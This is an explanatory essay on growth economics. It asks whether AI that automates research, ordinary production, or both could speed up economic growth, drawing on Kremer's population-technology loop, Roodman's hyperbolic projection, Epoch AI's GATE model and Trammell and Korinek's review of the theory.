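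If this theory is right, it matters what AI researchers work on. A million of them working on corn would use up the remaining improvements sooner, and growth in corn yields would then slow. They could add more to growth by starting new product lines. But in these models, inventors start a new line only if the market is large enough to repay them, and having more researchers does not by itself enlarge the market.

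### Talent and training

The number of researchers has grown much faster than the workforce. If the most able people went into research first, each expansion has drawn in people with less aptitude for it. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) combines a semi-endogenous growth model, in which workers choose between research and other jobs, with data on earnings in each. It finds that researchers' average ability has fallen substantially, and attributes a large part of the decline in research productivity to this rather than to ideas becoming harder to find.

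The fall in average ability is temporary, since it stops once the share of people in research stops rising, but Jones's β is permanent. Confusing the two makes future research look less rewarding than it will be. For example, if average ability had fallen by 1% a year in a way that pay did not reflect, effective research effort would have grown by 3.3% a year instead of 4.3%, and β would be about 2.5 and r about 0.4.

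Expanding research with AI would not lower the average quality of researchers, because the millionth copy of a good AI chemist would be as able as the first. If Ekerdt and Wu are right that expansion lowered the average among humans, the historical record understates how much AI researchers could add. But they attribute part of the decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find, which would affect AI too.

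Past discoveries may also make new ones harder by increasing how much people have to learn before they reach the frontier of a field. The economist Benjamin Jones argued this in 2009, when he found that inventors were getting older before their first patent and working in larger teams. This part of the difficulty might be much smaller for AI, because developers could train one system and copy it with everything it has learned, whereas each generation of people has to repeat the learning.

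### Red tape and culture

Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested in 2019 that researchers had become far less productive because of growing red tape and perhaps changes in culture. If so, ideas are as easy to find as ever, but institutions hinder researchers. Collison helped start the "progress studies" movement, which looks for ways to make research institutions work better. The magazine Asterisk describes the movement as partly a response to Bloom's findings.

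The recovery in drug approvals after 2007 shows that research productivity can rise again, which we wouldn't expect if the only factor were that ideas keep getting harder to find. It doesn't show that changes in the rules were responsible, since better science could have had the same effect. It is also hard to explain the decline in chip research by red tape. Research productivity there fell by 6.8% a year while chip density kept doubling every two years, and a red-tape explanation would have to account for a similar decline in industries with very different rules.

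How much AI could help would depend on which kind of red tape was to blame. AI could write grant applications and safety reports quickly and cheaply, but it could not shorten a compulsory waiting period. If regulators can review only a limited number of trials a year, more researchers would just lengthen the queue.

Trammell also mentions a model by Dinopoulos and Syropoulos (2007) in which growing efforts to capture the rewards of other people's work offset the growing capacity for research. AI could worsen that problem, since companies could automate patent disputes as easily as research.

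### The two effects on the case for AI research

None of the rival explanations convincingly restores Romer's assumption, but several suggest that r for AI researchers could be higher than 0.32. Whatever the exact value of r, automated research is more valuable but less able to sustain itself when new ideas are harder to find.

Automating research is more valuable if ideas are getting harder to find, because research labour becomes the scarce input. At the historical rate of decline in research productivity, the economy has to double its research effort about every 14 years to keep growing at the same pace, and the human population cannot do that indefinitely. Trammell points out that, on the standard version of Jones's theory, rich countries are already growing about as fast as they can. They are short of people able to do research, and AI could do that work. If ideas never got harder to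 find, a fixed number of human researchers could keep growth going for ever, and automating their work would be less urgent.

But the same difficulty means that each additional AI researcher achieves less. Suppose AI multiplied research effort tenfold overnight, and that effort then kept growing by 4% a year, as before. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, technology growth would jump from 1.3% to 13% a year. The acceleration would not last, as growth would fall to about 3.3% after ten years and 2.2% after twenty. Technology would eventually be about 2.1 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

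An acceleration lasts only if better technology brings in still more researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. Discoveries in one field can make research in others more productive, and higher output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

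With β at 3.1, the economy would need 8.6 times as many AI researchers each time technology doubled to keep growth steady. If the doubling also halved the cost of running each one, the same budget would pay for twice as many, so the budget would still have to grow to 4.3 times its size. In a field with returns like those of chips, a doubling would require only 15% more researchers, so the same budget would pay for more than enough of them and growth would speed up.

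## Did larger populations produce faster technological progress?

Karnofsky's argument assumes that for most of history, better technology fed more people, and the larger population produced more ideas. If this loop made growth speed up in the past, that is some evidence that idea production can accelerate whenever new ideas lead to more people looking for ideas.

### Kremer's derivation

The economist Michael Kremer put the loop into equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He starts from the fact that land is limited. If A is technology, P is population and s is land's share of output, then

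output = A · P^(1−s)

output per head = A / P^s

More people on the same land therefore produce less each. Kremer adds the assumption, from Thomas Malthus, that population grows when output per head is above the level at which births balance deaths, and shrinks when it is below. Over long periods output per head stays near that level, so A and P^s must rise together:

growth rate of A = s · (growth rate of P)

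If s is one third, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people at the same standard of living. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries between AD 1 and 1500 to test the assumption that living standards stay the same as technology improves. Countries with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but were not noticeably richer.

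The other half of the loop is the effect of people on ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. Because ideas are nonrival, each invention helps everyone, so technology grows in proportion to the number of people. This is Romer's equation with the whole population as researchers:

growth rate of A = δ · P

Putting the two halves together gives

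growth rate of P = (δ/s) · P

Twice as many people grow twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and growth is hyperbolic.

Romer's equation leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. With Jones's equation, which includes it, population growth is proportional to P^(λ−βs), so it accelerates only if r, the returns to research, is larger than land's share, s. If land's share is one third, doubling technology lets the same land feed 2³, or eight, times as many people. With β at 3.1, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the modern American economy, steady progress through that doubling takes 8.6 times as many researchers. The extra people would roughly offset the extra difficulty, and growth would hold steady instead of accelerating. Kremer calls a third a generous figure for land's share, and uses a tenth in an example where tools and buildings increase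 along with the population. At a tenth, doubling technology would let the same land feed about 1,000 times as many people, and growth would accelerate even with β at 3.1.

### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested his prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The table compares actual growth with what that rule alone would give.

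| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year to next estimate | Growth at 0.52% per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
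| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Population alone accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% if longer periods get more weight. The rule fits well from about 1500 to 1960 but poorly in 5000 BC, when population was growing more than ten times as fast as the rule implies. Population also grew faster in 1000 BC than in AD 1, even though there were three times as many people in AD 1. Kremer suggests that early growth may have come partly from people settling new land.

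The older figures are largely guesses. Estimates for dates after 200 BC rest mainly on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and earlier ones on archaeology. One widely used database gives a margin of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Datasets borrow from each other, so they offer little independent confirmation. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note published with the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces the main long-run output series back to the same 1978 population atlas that Kremer used.

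Kremer replies that random errors would tend to hide a link between population and growth, not create one. On his figures, population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.04% a year from then to AD 1, and by 0.07% a year from AD 1 to 1600. The data are good enough to show that growth sped up over thousands of years, but not whether it did so smoothly.

### Regions cut off by rising seas

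Data for the world as a whole can't separate the effect of population from that of anything else that rose at the same time, so Kremer looked for societies that had developed separately. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, the sea covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small, nearby Flinders Island. If each region started with similar technology and a population in proportion to its land, the larger regions should have had more inventors and made faster technological progress.

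The table shows his figures for around 1500, just after Columbus. For the last column he assumed that every region started with 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the strength of the loop to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
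| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Tasmanians had also stopped making bone tools, so a small population may lose old ideas as well as find fewer new ones. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no effect on technology, the chance of the five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

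That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because land area could affect technology in other ways. A larger landmass has more climates and more wild species to domesticate, so its people might start farming earlier even if extra inventors made no difference. The quantitative fit is also weak. The predicted density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual one, though Kremer raises it to about 0.2 by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. Matching the Old World's density requires a loop about six times as strong as the one he found in the world series.

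### China, and causes other than population

Within the Old World, population does not predict which region industrialised first. By Kremer's figures, China had about 330 million people in 1800 and Europe had 180 million, yet the industrial revolution began in Britain. Kremer replies that regions can use ideas developed elsewhere. Belgium is rich mostly for this reason, so its own size hardly matters. The theory therefore predicts a link between population and technological progress only for regions without contact or for the world as a whole. This is a fair reply, but it leaves very few cases on which to test the theory.

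Crowding might also make each person less inventive, since poor people have less time and money for experiments. Kremer works out how strong this effect would have to be to outweigh the gain from having more people. If land's share of output is one third, 1% more people lowers output per head by a third of 1%. Total invention would then fall only if inventiveness depended steeply on income, with a person's chance of inventing something rising faster than the cube of their income.

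Institutions are harder to set aside. Kremer accepts that they may explain most differences between countries, and most changes over shorter periods, but he expects them to average out over thousands of years. But they might not if they improved steadily, for example as states learned to protect inventors' profits. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable*, Jones (1999) simulated an economy with both the population loop and changing institutions. The loop was essential, but the most important single factor in the move to modern growth was arguably a rise in the share of output that went to inventors.

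Trade, printing and a culture that respected practical experiment could also have sped up progress, even without population growth, by helping people learn from each other. All three spread as population rose, so better contact between people may explain part of the effect that Kremer attributes to having more of them. If so, a million AI researchers working in isolation would add less than his equation implies, though AI systems could presumably share findings more easily than medieval farmers could.

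### Roodman's projection

In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes that they were joking. David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt with world output, Y, in place of population. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the core of the model is

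growth rate of Y = c · Y^B + random shocks

where c is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is above 0, growth rises with the size of the economy, and without shocks output becomes infinite at a finite date. Shocks such as plagues carry forward, since an economy that shrinks this century also grows more slowly in the next.

Using output estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman puts B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. In his model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years, and there is almost no chance that this never happens.

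The date is not very sensitive to the size of the ancient economy. Dividing the oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller cuts to later ones, moves it to 2050, and multiplying them instead moves it to 2043. The date may be more sensitive to Roodman's assumption that, where he lacked income figures before 1500, income per head moved in the same direction as population. His series therefore shows income per head falling after the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

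Slow recent growth is a bigger problem for the projection. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year, but a curve that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by more than 6% a year in 2019. With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last, so the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9. All future doublings together would take 41 years, so output would reach infinity in 2060. Roodman finds that output ran ahead of the model's predictions in the nineteenth century but has fallen further and further behind them since 1960. When he fits the model to output per head instead, it performs much worse, and the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BC.

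Physical limits rule out infinite output, so Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up again or collapse. When his model includes natural resources that production uses up, simulated output soars and then falls to zero.

### Steady acceleration or separate jumps?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, explains the same history without hyperbolic growth. His *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fits two million years of world output with three phases of exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Output multiplied by a few hundred in each phase and grew about a hundred times as fast as in the phase before.

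Hanson tentatively suggests that another phase could begin within the next century, with output doubling in days. Speeding up today's growth a hundredfold would shorten the doubling time from 19 years to about 70 days. But the history contains only two transitions between phases, so it is weak evidence about whether a third will come. His output series comes from DeLong (1998), who estimated early incomes from Kremer's population figures, so it is no more certain than those figures.

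Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed this literature in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, also doubts that growth accelerated smoothly. He gathers radiocarbon evidence that the start of farming brought a distinct acceleration in several regions. In his view, Kremer's regressions show only that population growth has increased, which everyone already knew. Three separate exponential phases, or three bursts of growth that each levelled off, would produce the same increase. In the comments on his review, he says the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth is that growth wandered irregularly below a rough ceiling in each era, and that farming and then industry raised the ceiling.

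Roodman replied there that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1, but any B above 0 also leads to infinity. He also defends the regressions because Kremer checked whether his errors looked random, as they should if the model has the right form. But Roodman accepts that growth may have come in episodes, and that these may all be over.

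Smooth growth in one place can also look like a jump in world totals. Suppose a region with 1% of world output grows by 3% a year while the rest of the world stands still. World output at first grows by 0.03% a year, too little to notice in historical data. After 150 years the region produces almost half of all output and world growth is about 1.4% a year, although neither part's growth rate has changed.

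If the population loop caused the acceleration, automating research could restart it by substituting AI for additional people. If farming and industry were one-off jumps with their own causes, the past is little evidence of whether AI would cause another. The data from before 1500 aren't good enough to choose between these two explanations with any confidence.

### How richer families broke the loop

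The acceleration, whatever its cause, had stopped by the second half of the twentieth century. On Kremer's figures, world population passed 2 billion in about 1930 and 4 billion in about 1974. At his fitted rate, it would have doubled again in 24 years, to 8 billion, but in 1998 DeLong counted only 6 billion people. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a blog post on the same data, shows the doubling time of the world economy falling in an almost straight line towards zero until 1960.

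Kremer's full model explains the break without war or famine. Technology can grow ever faster, but people can only have children so quickly. If land's share of output is one third, technology growth of 1% a year can support population growth of 3% a year without a fall in output per head. World population growth peaked at about 2%. Once technology can support faster population growth than families can produce, output per head begins to rise.

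Richer parents have more surviving children up to a point, beyond which they have fewer. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, and where skills pay well, they may prefer to have fewer children and educate them more. Worldwide, births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, and by 2019 population growth had slowed to around 1% a year.

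Davidson notes in his full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, that output per head in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, partly because a growing share of people went into research. Roodman finds this steady growth harder to explain than the earlier acceleration, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

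AI could restore the link between higher output and more researchers, because a company's demand for AI systems does not fall as it gets richer. The company has a reason to buy another system if it earns more than it costs, and higher output helps pay for more of them. These new researchers also would not need twenty years to grow up.

The historical loop gives weaker support to the case for automating research alone. For most of history, few people did research as a separate job. The farmers and smiths who had the ideas also grew the food and made the tools that supported the next generation of inventors. AI that did only research would take over producing ideas but leave people to build the chips and power stations that more AI researchers would need.

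## What would matching humans at ordinary jobs do to growth?

Under general task parity, machines would build the chips and power stations while people kept doing the research. We can isolate what machines doing ordinary work would add to growth by assuming that technology stays fixed, so that nobody finds a better way to make anything. Growth then depends on whether machines take over some of the work or all of it, and on how quickly they can make more machines.

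### Automating part of the work

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which sets out a model of how AI investment could change the world economy, includes an example of partial automation. Production takes many different tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, θ, is two thirds. Machines take over a third of the tasks and can do an unlimited amount of them, while the same number of people as before do each of the others. In general, automating a share f of the tasks in this way multiplies output by

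(1 − f)^(−θ/(1 − θ))

When f is one third, this is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 50% more workers, and output rises to about 3.4 times its old level.

If the 2.25-fold rise takes 20 years, it adds about 4 percentage points to annual growth over that period. Output then stays higher (a level effect), but growth returns to its old rate because the tasks that people do limit output again.

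Growth can last longer if automation keeps spreading. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, shows that output can grow steadily if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and capital is plentiful. In the example above, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year would raise output by about 3% a year if displaced workers moved to other tasks. On this view, today's growth already reflects a good deal of automation.

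### Automating all of it

Once machines can do every task, output is proportional to capital. Twice as many machines make twice as much, because there is no shortage of workers to hold them back. If it takes v units of capital to make one unit of output a year, output is K/v. A share s of output goes into new capital, and a share d of existing capital wears out each year, so

dK/dt = s · K/v − d · K

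growth rate = s/v − d

The table works this out for two economies that both save 25% of output and lose 5% of their capital a year.

| | Three units of capital per unit of output | One unit of capital per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 300 | 100 |
| Output in the first year | 100 | 100 |
| Saved and invested | 25 | 25 |
| Worn out | 15 | 5 |
| Net addition to capital | 10 | 20 |
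| Growth per year | 3.3% | 20% |
| Time to double | 21 years | just under 4 years |

The first economy grows no faster than the world economy has in recent decades, although it does so without new ideas or more people. The second approaches explosive growth. The two differ only in how much their machines produce, and therefore in how quickly the machines can make more of themselves.

Growth also depends on how much the economy saves. The first economy would grow by 8.3% a year if it saved 40% of its income, and would stop growing if it saved 15%. Automation could raise or lower saving, since it shifts income from wages to the owners of capital. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital save more than wage earners, but they also cite models in which retired people own much of the capital and spend it.

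### What a machine worker would have to cost

In economic terms, a machine that reproduces itself quickly is a cheap machine. *GATE* starts with world output of $110 trillion, capital of $450 trillion and 3.6 billion workers, or about $31,000 of output and $125,000 of capital per worker. Trammell and Korinek give a formula for an economy that can spend its capital either on equipment or on robots that replace people. Putting *GATE*'s figures into this formula, with an output elasticity of 0.35 for equipment, gives the growth rates below. The calculation assumes that each robot does the work of one average worker, that its price includes the computers it runs on, and that saving and wear are as before.

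| Price of one robot | Price in years of average world pay | Output per $1 of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $63,000 | 3.2 | $0.20 | 0% |
| $29,000 | 1.5 | $0.33 | 3.3% |
| $15,000 | 0.8 | $0.51 | 7.7% |
| $5,300 | 0.3 | $1.00 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 0.05 | $2.95 | 69% |

For 20% growth, a robot would have to cost about three months' pay for the worker it replaces. A robot that ran day and night might replace three or four people, so it could cost three or four times as much and still produce that growth. The calculation is rough because it treats all work as alike and all capital as equally durable.

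By the same formula, firms would start buying robots once the price fell to about $230,000. At prices between $230,000 and $63,000, though, growth from accumulating robots would gradually stop. Full automation could therefore be profitable well before it made growth any faster. Trammell and Korinek add that if machines able to do all work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if the machines never get cheaper.

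Machines might also become able to make other machines while consumer goods still needed people. If a 1% rise in capital raised the output of consumer goods by 0.4%, 20% growth in machines would mean 8% growth in consumption. That holds only if θ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is exactly 1 in making consumer goods. If it is lower, the shortage of people eventually limits consumption.

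### Models that find large effects

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, whereas the effect of automating research alone is more ambiguous. Automating production would raise growth partly because human researchers would keep improving technology. If they raised it by 1.3% a year, each machine would produce a little more every year, and growth in the first economy would climb from 3.3% to about 11% after 50 years. Trammell and Korinek also report no sign of such a change in economic data up to 2025. Capital and labour remain complements, and growth has not picked up.

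Epoch AI's model, *GATE*, follows the whole transition. Spending on chips, and on research into chips and software, increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of task and lets more AI workers run at once. These workers raise output, which pays for more investment. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch, describes this as turning labour into something an economy can accumulate. The model holds technology outside AI constant but lets chips and software improve, so it goes somewhat beyond automation with fixed technology.

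Two features slow the process. Tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest, because the default θ between tasks is about 0.6, and building capital quickly costs extra. For example, expanding the stock by half in one year costs 25% more than spreading the expansion over a long period. Epoch AI still finds dramatic gains over roughly a decade, and says the simulations led it to consider explosive growth possible in a wider range of scenarios than before.

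The size of the investment is a reason for caution. In one set of simulations, the best policy for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI, nearly a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Epoch lists this sudden shift in spending among the model's unrealistic predictions. The shift happens partly because a single planner makes all the investment decisions and counts every benefit to society, while a real company would count only its own profits. In the model, AI can also do physical work without robots, and by default displaced workers can change jobs instantly.

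Users can make the planner undervalue research or leave it unsure whether full automation is possible. Epoch AI says that more than a fifth of output may go into AI even under that uncertainty. The model also leaves out all technological progress outside AI, which causes an error in the other direction. In the model, as in the simple formula, growth levels off once automation is complete. *GATE* suggests adding idea production to the model to test whether growth would really level off.

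### Models that find small or bounded effects

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT. He estimated that AI could affect about a fifth of the economy's tasks, but would be profitable to use within ten years for less than a quarter of those, or a little under 5% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by average cost savings of about 15% gives a rise in TFP of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon used different estimates in the same framework and got a median of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

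Neither figure is an estimate for general task parity. Acemoglu took his cost savings from trials of early chatbots in writing and customer service, and he forecast the next ten years. Multiplying tasks by savings is reasonable while AI does a small part of the work, but it doesn't account for machines that build more machines, the source of the 20% growth rate above.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers AI that can do all work, given enough compute. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which doesn't have to. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes over at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Output then grows at the same rate as compute, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Growth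 doesn't explode in his model, even if AI does science too.

In Restrepo's model, growth stays bounded because he takes the growth of compute as given, but it could still be fast. By his figures, the world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or by 29% a year. An economy growing at that rate would double in less than three years.

Compute may not keep growing so fast. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that much of its past growth came from better chips. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, though the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. If neither chips nor algorithms improved, twice as much computing power would cost about twice as much. Restrepo's economy would then grow at s/v − d like any other automated economy, with data centres as part of its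 capital.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that firms would automate work as soon as AI could do it. They cite a study estimating that, for tasks computer vision can already handle, employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if costs halved every year. But they also argue that AI need not match people at everything for output to grow without limit. For example, machines may never replace athletes, since people watch sport partly for the human struggle, but growth doesn't depend on having more athletes.

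### Land, materials and energy

Machines need space, metals and energy as well as other machines. Suppose natural resources are fixed and account for 5% of output. Doubling the number of machines then raises output by 93% instead of 100%. Each machine produces slightly less than before, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves.

How soon growth stops depends heavily on the resource share. In the economy that starts with one unit of capital per unit of output, a 5% share would let output rise about 19 trillion-fold, far more than is physically possible. A 30% share would stop growth once output was 43 times its starting level. *GATE* allows shares up to 30% but sets the share to zero by default.

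Trammell and Korinek put the actual share below 5% and say it isn't noticeably rising. They think it could rise as machines multiply if nothing else can easily replace natural resources, and output would then reach a ceiling much sooner. But they don't expect a hard limit in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground. Rare-earth metals are widespread in low concentrations, so supplies should last if there is enough energy to refine them. Thompson and colleagues are less confident, because Restrepo's results require AI to overcome shortages of materials, space and energy, not just workers.

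If energy use grew in step with output, a 5,000-fold increase would take about 260 years at 3.3% growth but 47 years at 20%. Energy from the sun could therefore limit very fast growth within a lifetime, though by then the economy would be thousands of times larger.

Progress by human researchers could raise growth much more once machines do the ordinary work. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed resource, long-run growth equals technology growth divided by the resource's share of output. If that share is 5%, technology growth of 1.3% a year would eventually produce output growth of 26% a year. The same progress produces growth of only about 2% a year when people do the ordinary work and capital accounts for a third of output.

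### Learning by doing

Technology would probably keep improving even without researchers. People get better at making something as they make more of it, which economists call learning by doing. Epoch AI attributes about half of American TFP growth since 1988 to formal research. It credits much of the rest to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge, though it doesn't measure these separately. It argues that a much larger automated economy would make faster progress in all these ways, and that growth might reach ten times today's rate or more.

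Suppose that each time the number of machines doubles, experience raises output per machine by 5%. Once there are about 1,000 times as many machines, growth would have risen from 3.3% to 8.6% a year in the slower economy and from 20% to 36% in the faster one. A fixed resource with a 5% share would reduce output per machine by about 3.4% with each doubling, so growth would still accelerate. If experience added only 3%, growth would slow down instead. A small difference in how much machines improve with experience could therefore determine whether growth speeds up or slows down, and there has not yet been a fully automated economy in which to measure that improvement.

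Research may also depend on ordinary work. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI researchers could need information that comes only from making and using things. If so, even a large number of AI researchers would make limited progress unless the rest of the economy grew too.

The gains from learning by doing also depend on whether AI would find better methods on the job, as people do. AI that followed existing methods perfectly but never improved them would bring only the growth that comes from adding more machines.

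## What changes when research itself is automated?

If research is automated instead, machines look for better methods while people grow the food, drive the lorries and build whatever the machines invent. Jones's equation still describes how research effort produces ideas, but the amount of effort now depends on how many machines the economy can afford, rather than on how many people can do research. Each new idea makes the economy richer, so it can afford more machines.

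### One turn of the loop

Suppose a fixed share of output is spent on machines that do research as well as people do, and that each machine always costs the same. The machines do only general research, which excludes work on the chips and software that AI runs on. An idea then raises technology, A, by 1%, with the following effects.

1. The same workers and equipment produce 1% more.
2. Some of the extra output goes into new equipment, which raises output again. With capital's share of output, α, at 0.4, 1% more equipment adds 0.4% to output, which pays for 0.4% more equipment, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … equals 1/(1 − α), so output ends up 1.67% higher.
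3. Spending on machine researchers rises with output, so their number also grows by 1.67%.
4. With returns to research, r, at 0.32, the extra researchers eventually raise technology by another 0.32 × 1.67%, or 0.53%.

The strength of the loop is therefore r/(1 − α), or 0.32/0.6 = 0.53. The second turn adds 0.28% to technology and the third adds 0.15%. All the turns together raise the original 1% gain to about 2.1%. If people did the research and their number did not depend on output, the gain would have stayed at 1%.

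If the strength were exactly 1, each turn would add as much as the one before, and technology could grow at a steady rate without population growth. If it were above 1, each turn would add more than the last, and growth would be explosive. With α at 0.4, the strength is above 1 only if r is above 0.6.

The equation for the growth rate leads to the same threshold. Once equipment has caught up, output is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)) for a fixed population, and the number of machine researchers is proportional to output. Putting this in place of R in g = R^λ / A^β gives

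g ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, the exponent is 1.67 − 3.1, or −1.43, so growth still slows as technology advances. If the number of researchers never changed, the exponent would be −3.1. Each time technology doubles, the economy needs 8.6 times as many researchers to keep growth steady, and the richer economy can pay for 3.2 times as many. Growth falls to 37% of its previous rate with each doubling, whereas with a fixed number of researchers it would fall to 12%.

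### A large gain without an explosion

Growth can rise substantially without exploding. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology grows in the long run by 0.32% a year with human researchers and about 0.69% with machine researchers. Trammell and Korinek find a smaller increase, from a third of the population growth rate to a half. Their loop has a strength of one third because they measure technology by what it adds to output after equipment has caught up, and so do not divide r by 0.6.

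The change in long-run growth also doesn't include the burst of progress when machines first enter research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing capacity of these chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. Spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2% of American output, so it could rise a long way before a shortage of people to build the chips became a constraint.

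Suppose again that AI made research effort ten times as large overnight, but that research effort then grew in proportion to output. Technology would eventually be nearly five times as advanced as it would otherwise be, compared with 2.1 times without this feedback from output to research. Output would be about 14 times as high, although people would still be doing all the ordinary work. If the population grew by 1% a year and equipment kept up with output, technology growth would jump to 13% a year as before, then fall to about 5% after ten years and 3% after twenty. These estimates are on the optimistic side, because people would have to build the factories, which takes years.

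Trammell and Korinek add that the burst could become permanent in practice. Machine researchers could work on building machines that do ordinary jobs, and if they succeeded, machines would no longer be limited to general research.

### When machines also do ordinary work

In the slower of the two fully automated economies in the previous section, investment adds 8.3% to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 5%, so the stock grows 3.3% a year. If technology doubles, each machine produces twice as much, so investment adds 16.7% and the stock grows 11.7% a year.

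While people do the ordinary work, a better method raises output to a higher level, which funds a certain number of extra researchers. Once machines do both the ordinary work and the research, a better method makes the stock of machines grow faster from then on, so the number of machine researchers also grows faster. In the table, technology grows at r times the growth rate of the machines, where r is still 0.32.

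| Technology (start = 1) | Growth of machines per year | Growth of technology per year | Time until technology doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 65 years |
| 2 | 11.7% | 3.7% | 19 years |
| 4 | 28% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 8 | 62% | 20% | 3.5 years |

These doubling times are approximate because the calculation holds each growth rate constant until the next doubling. But they keep shrinking, and each of the later ones is roughly half the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about a century. With a lower r, the doublings would take longer, but growth would still become explosive. At the 0.14 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for research on corn seed, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long.

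The 65-year doubling time in the first row is longer than the 53 years technology takes to double when human research effort grows by 4% a year. Unless automation also greatly increases the number of researchers, machine researchers in this economy would take decades to outdo the people they replaced.

The general rule is to divide r by the share of output that goes to inputs the economy can't expand by spending more. Today the main one is labour. In the farming societies that Kremer studied, it was land, because extra output fed more people and so increased the supply of labour. In a fully automated economy, it would be natural resources.

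| Case | Input that output cannot add to | Its share of output | Strength of the loop (r = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming societies | Land | 1/3 | 0.96 |
| Farming societies, if tools and buildings also increase | Land | 1/10 | 3.2 |
| AI does general research, people do ordinary work | Labour | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| AI does research and ordinary work | Natural resources | 0.05 | 6.4 |
| The same, with scarcer resources | Natural resources | 0.3 | 1.1 |

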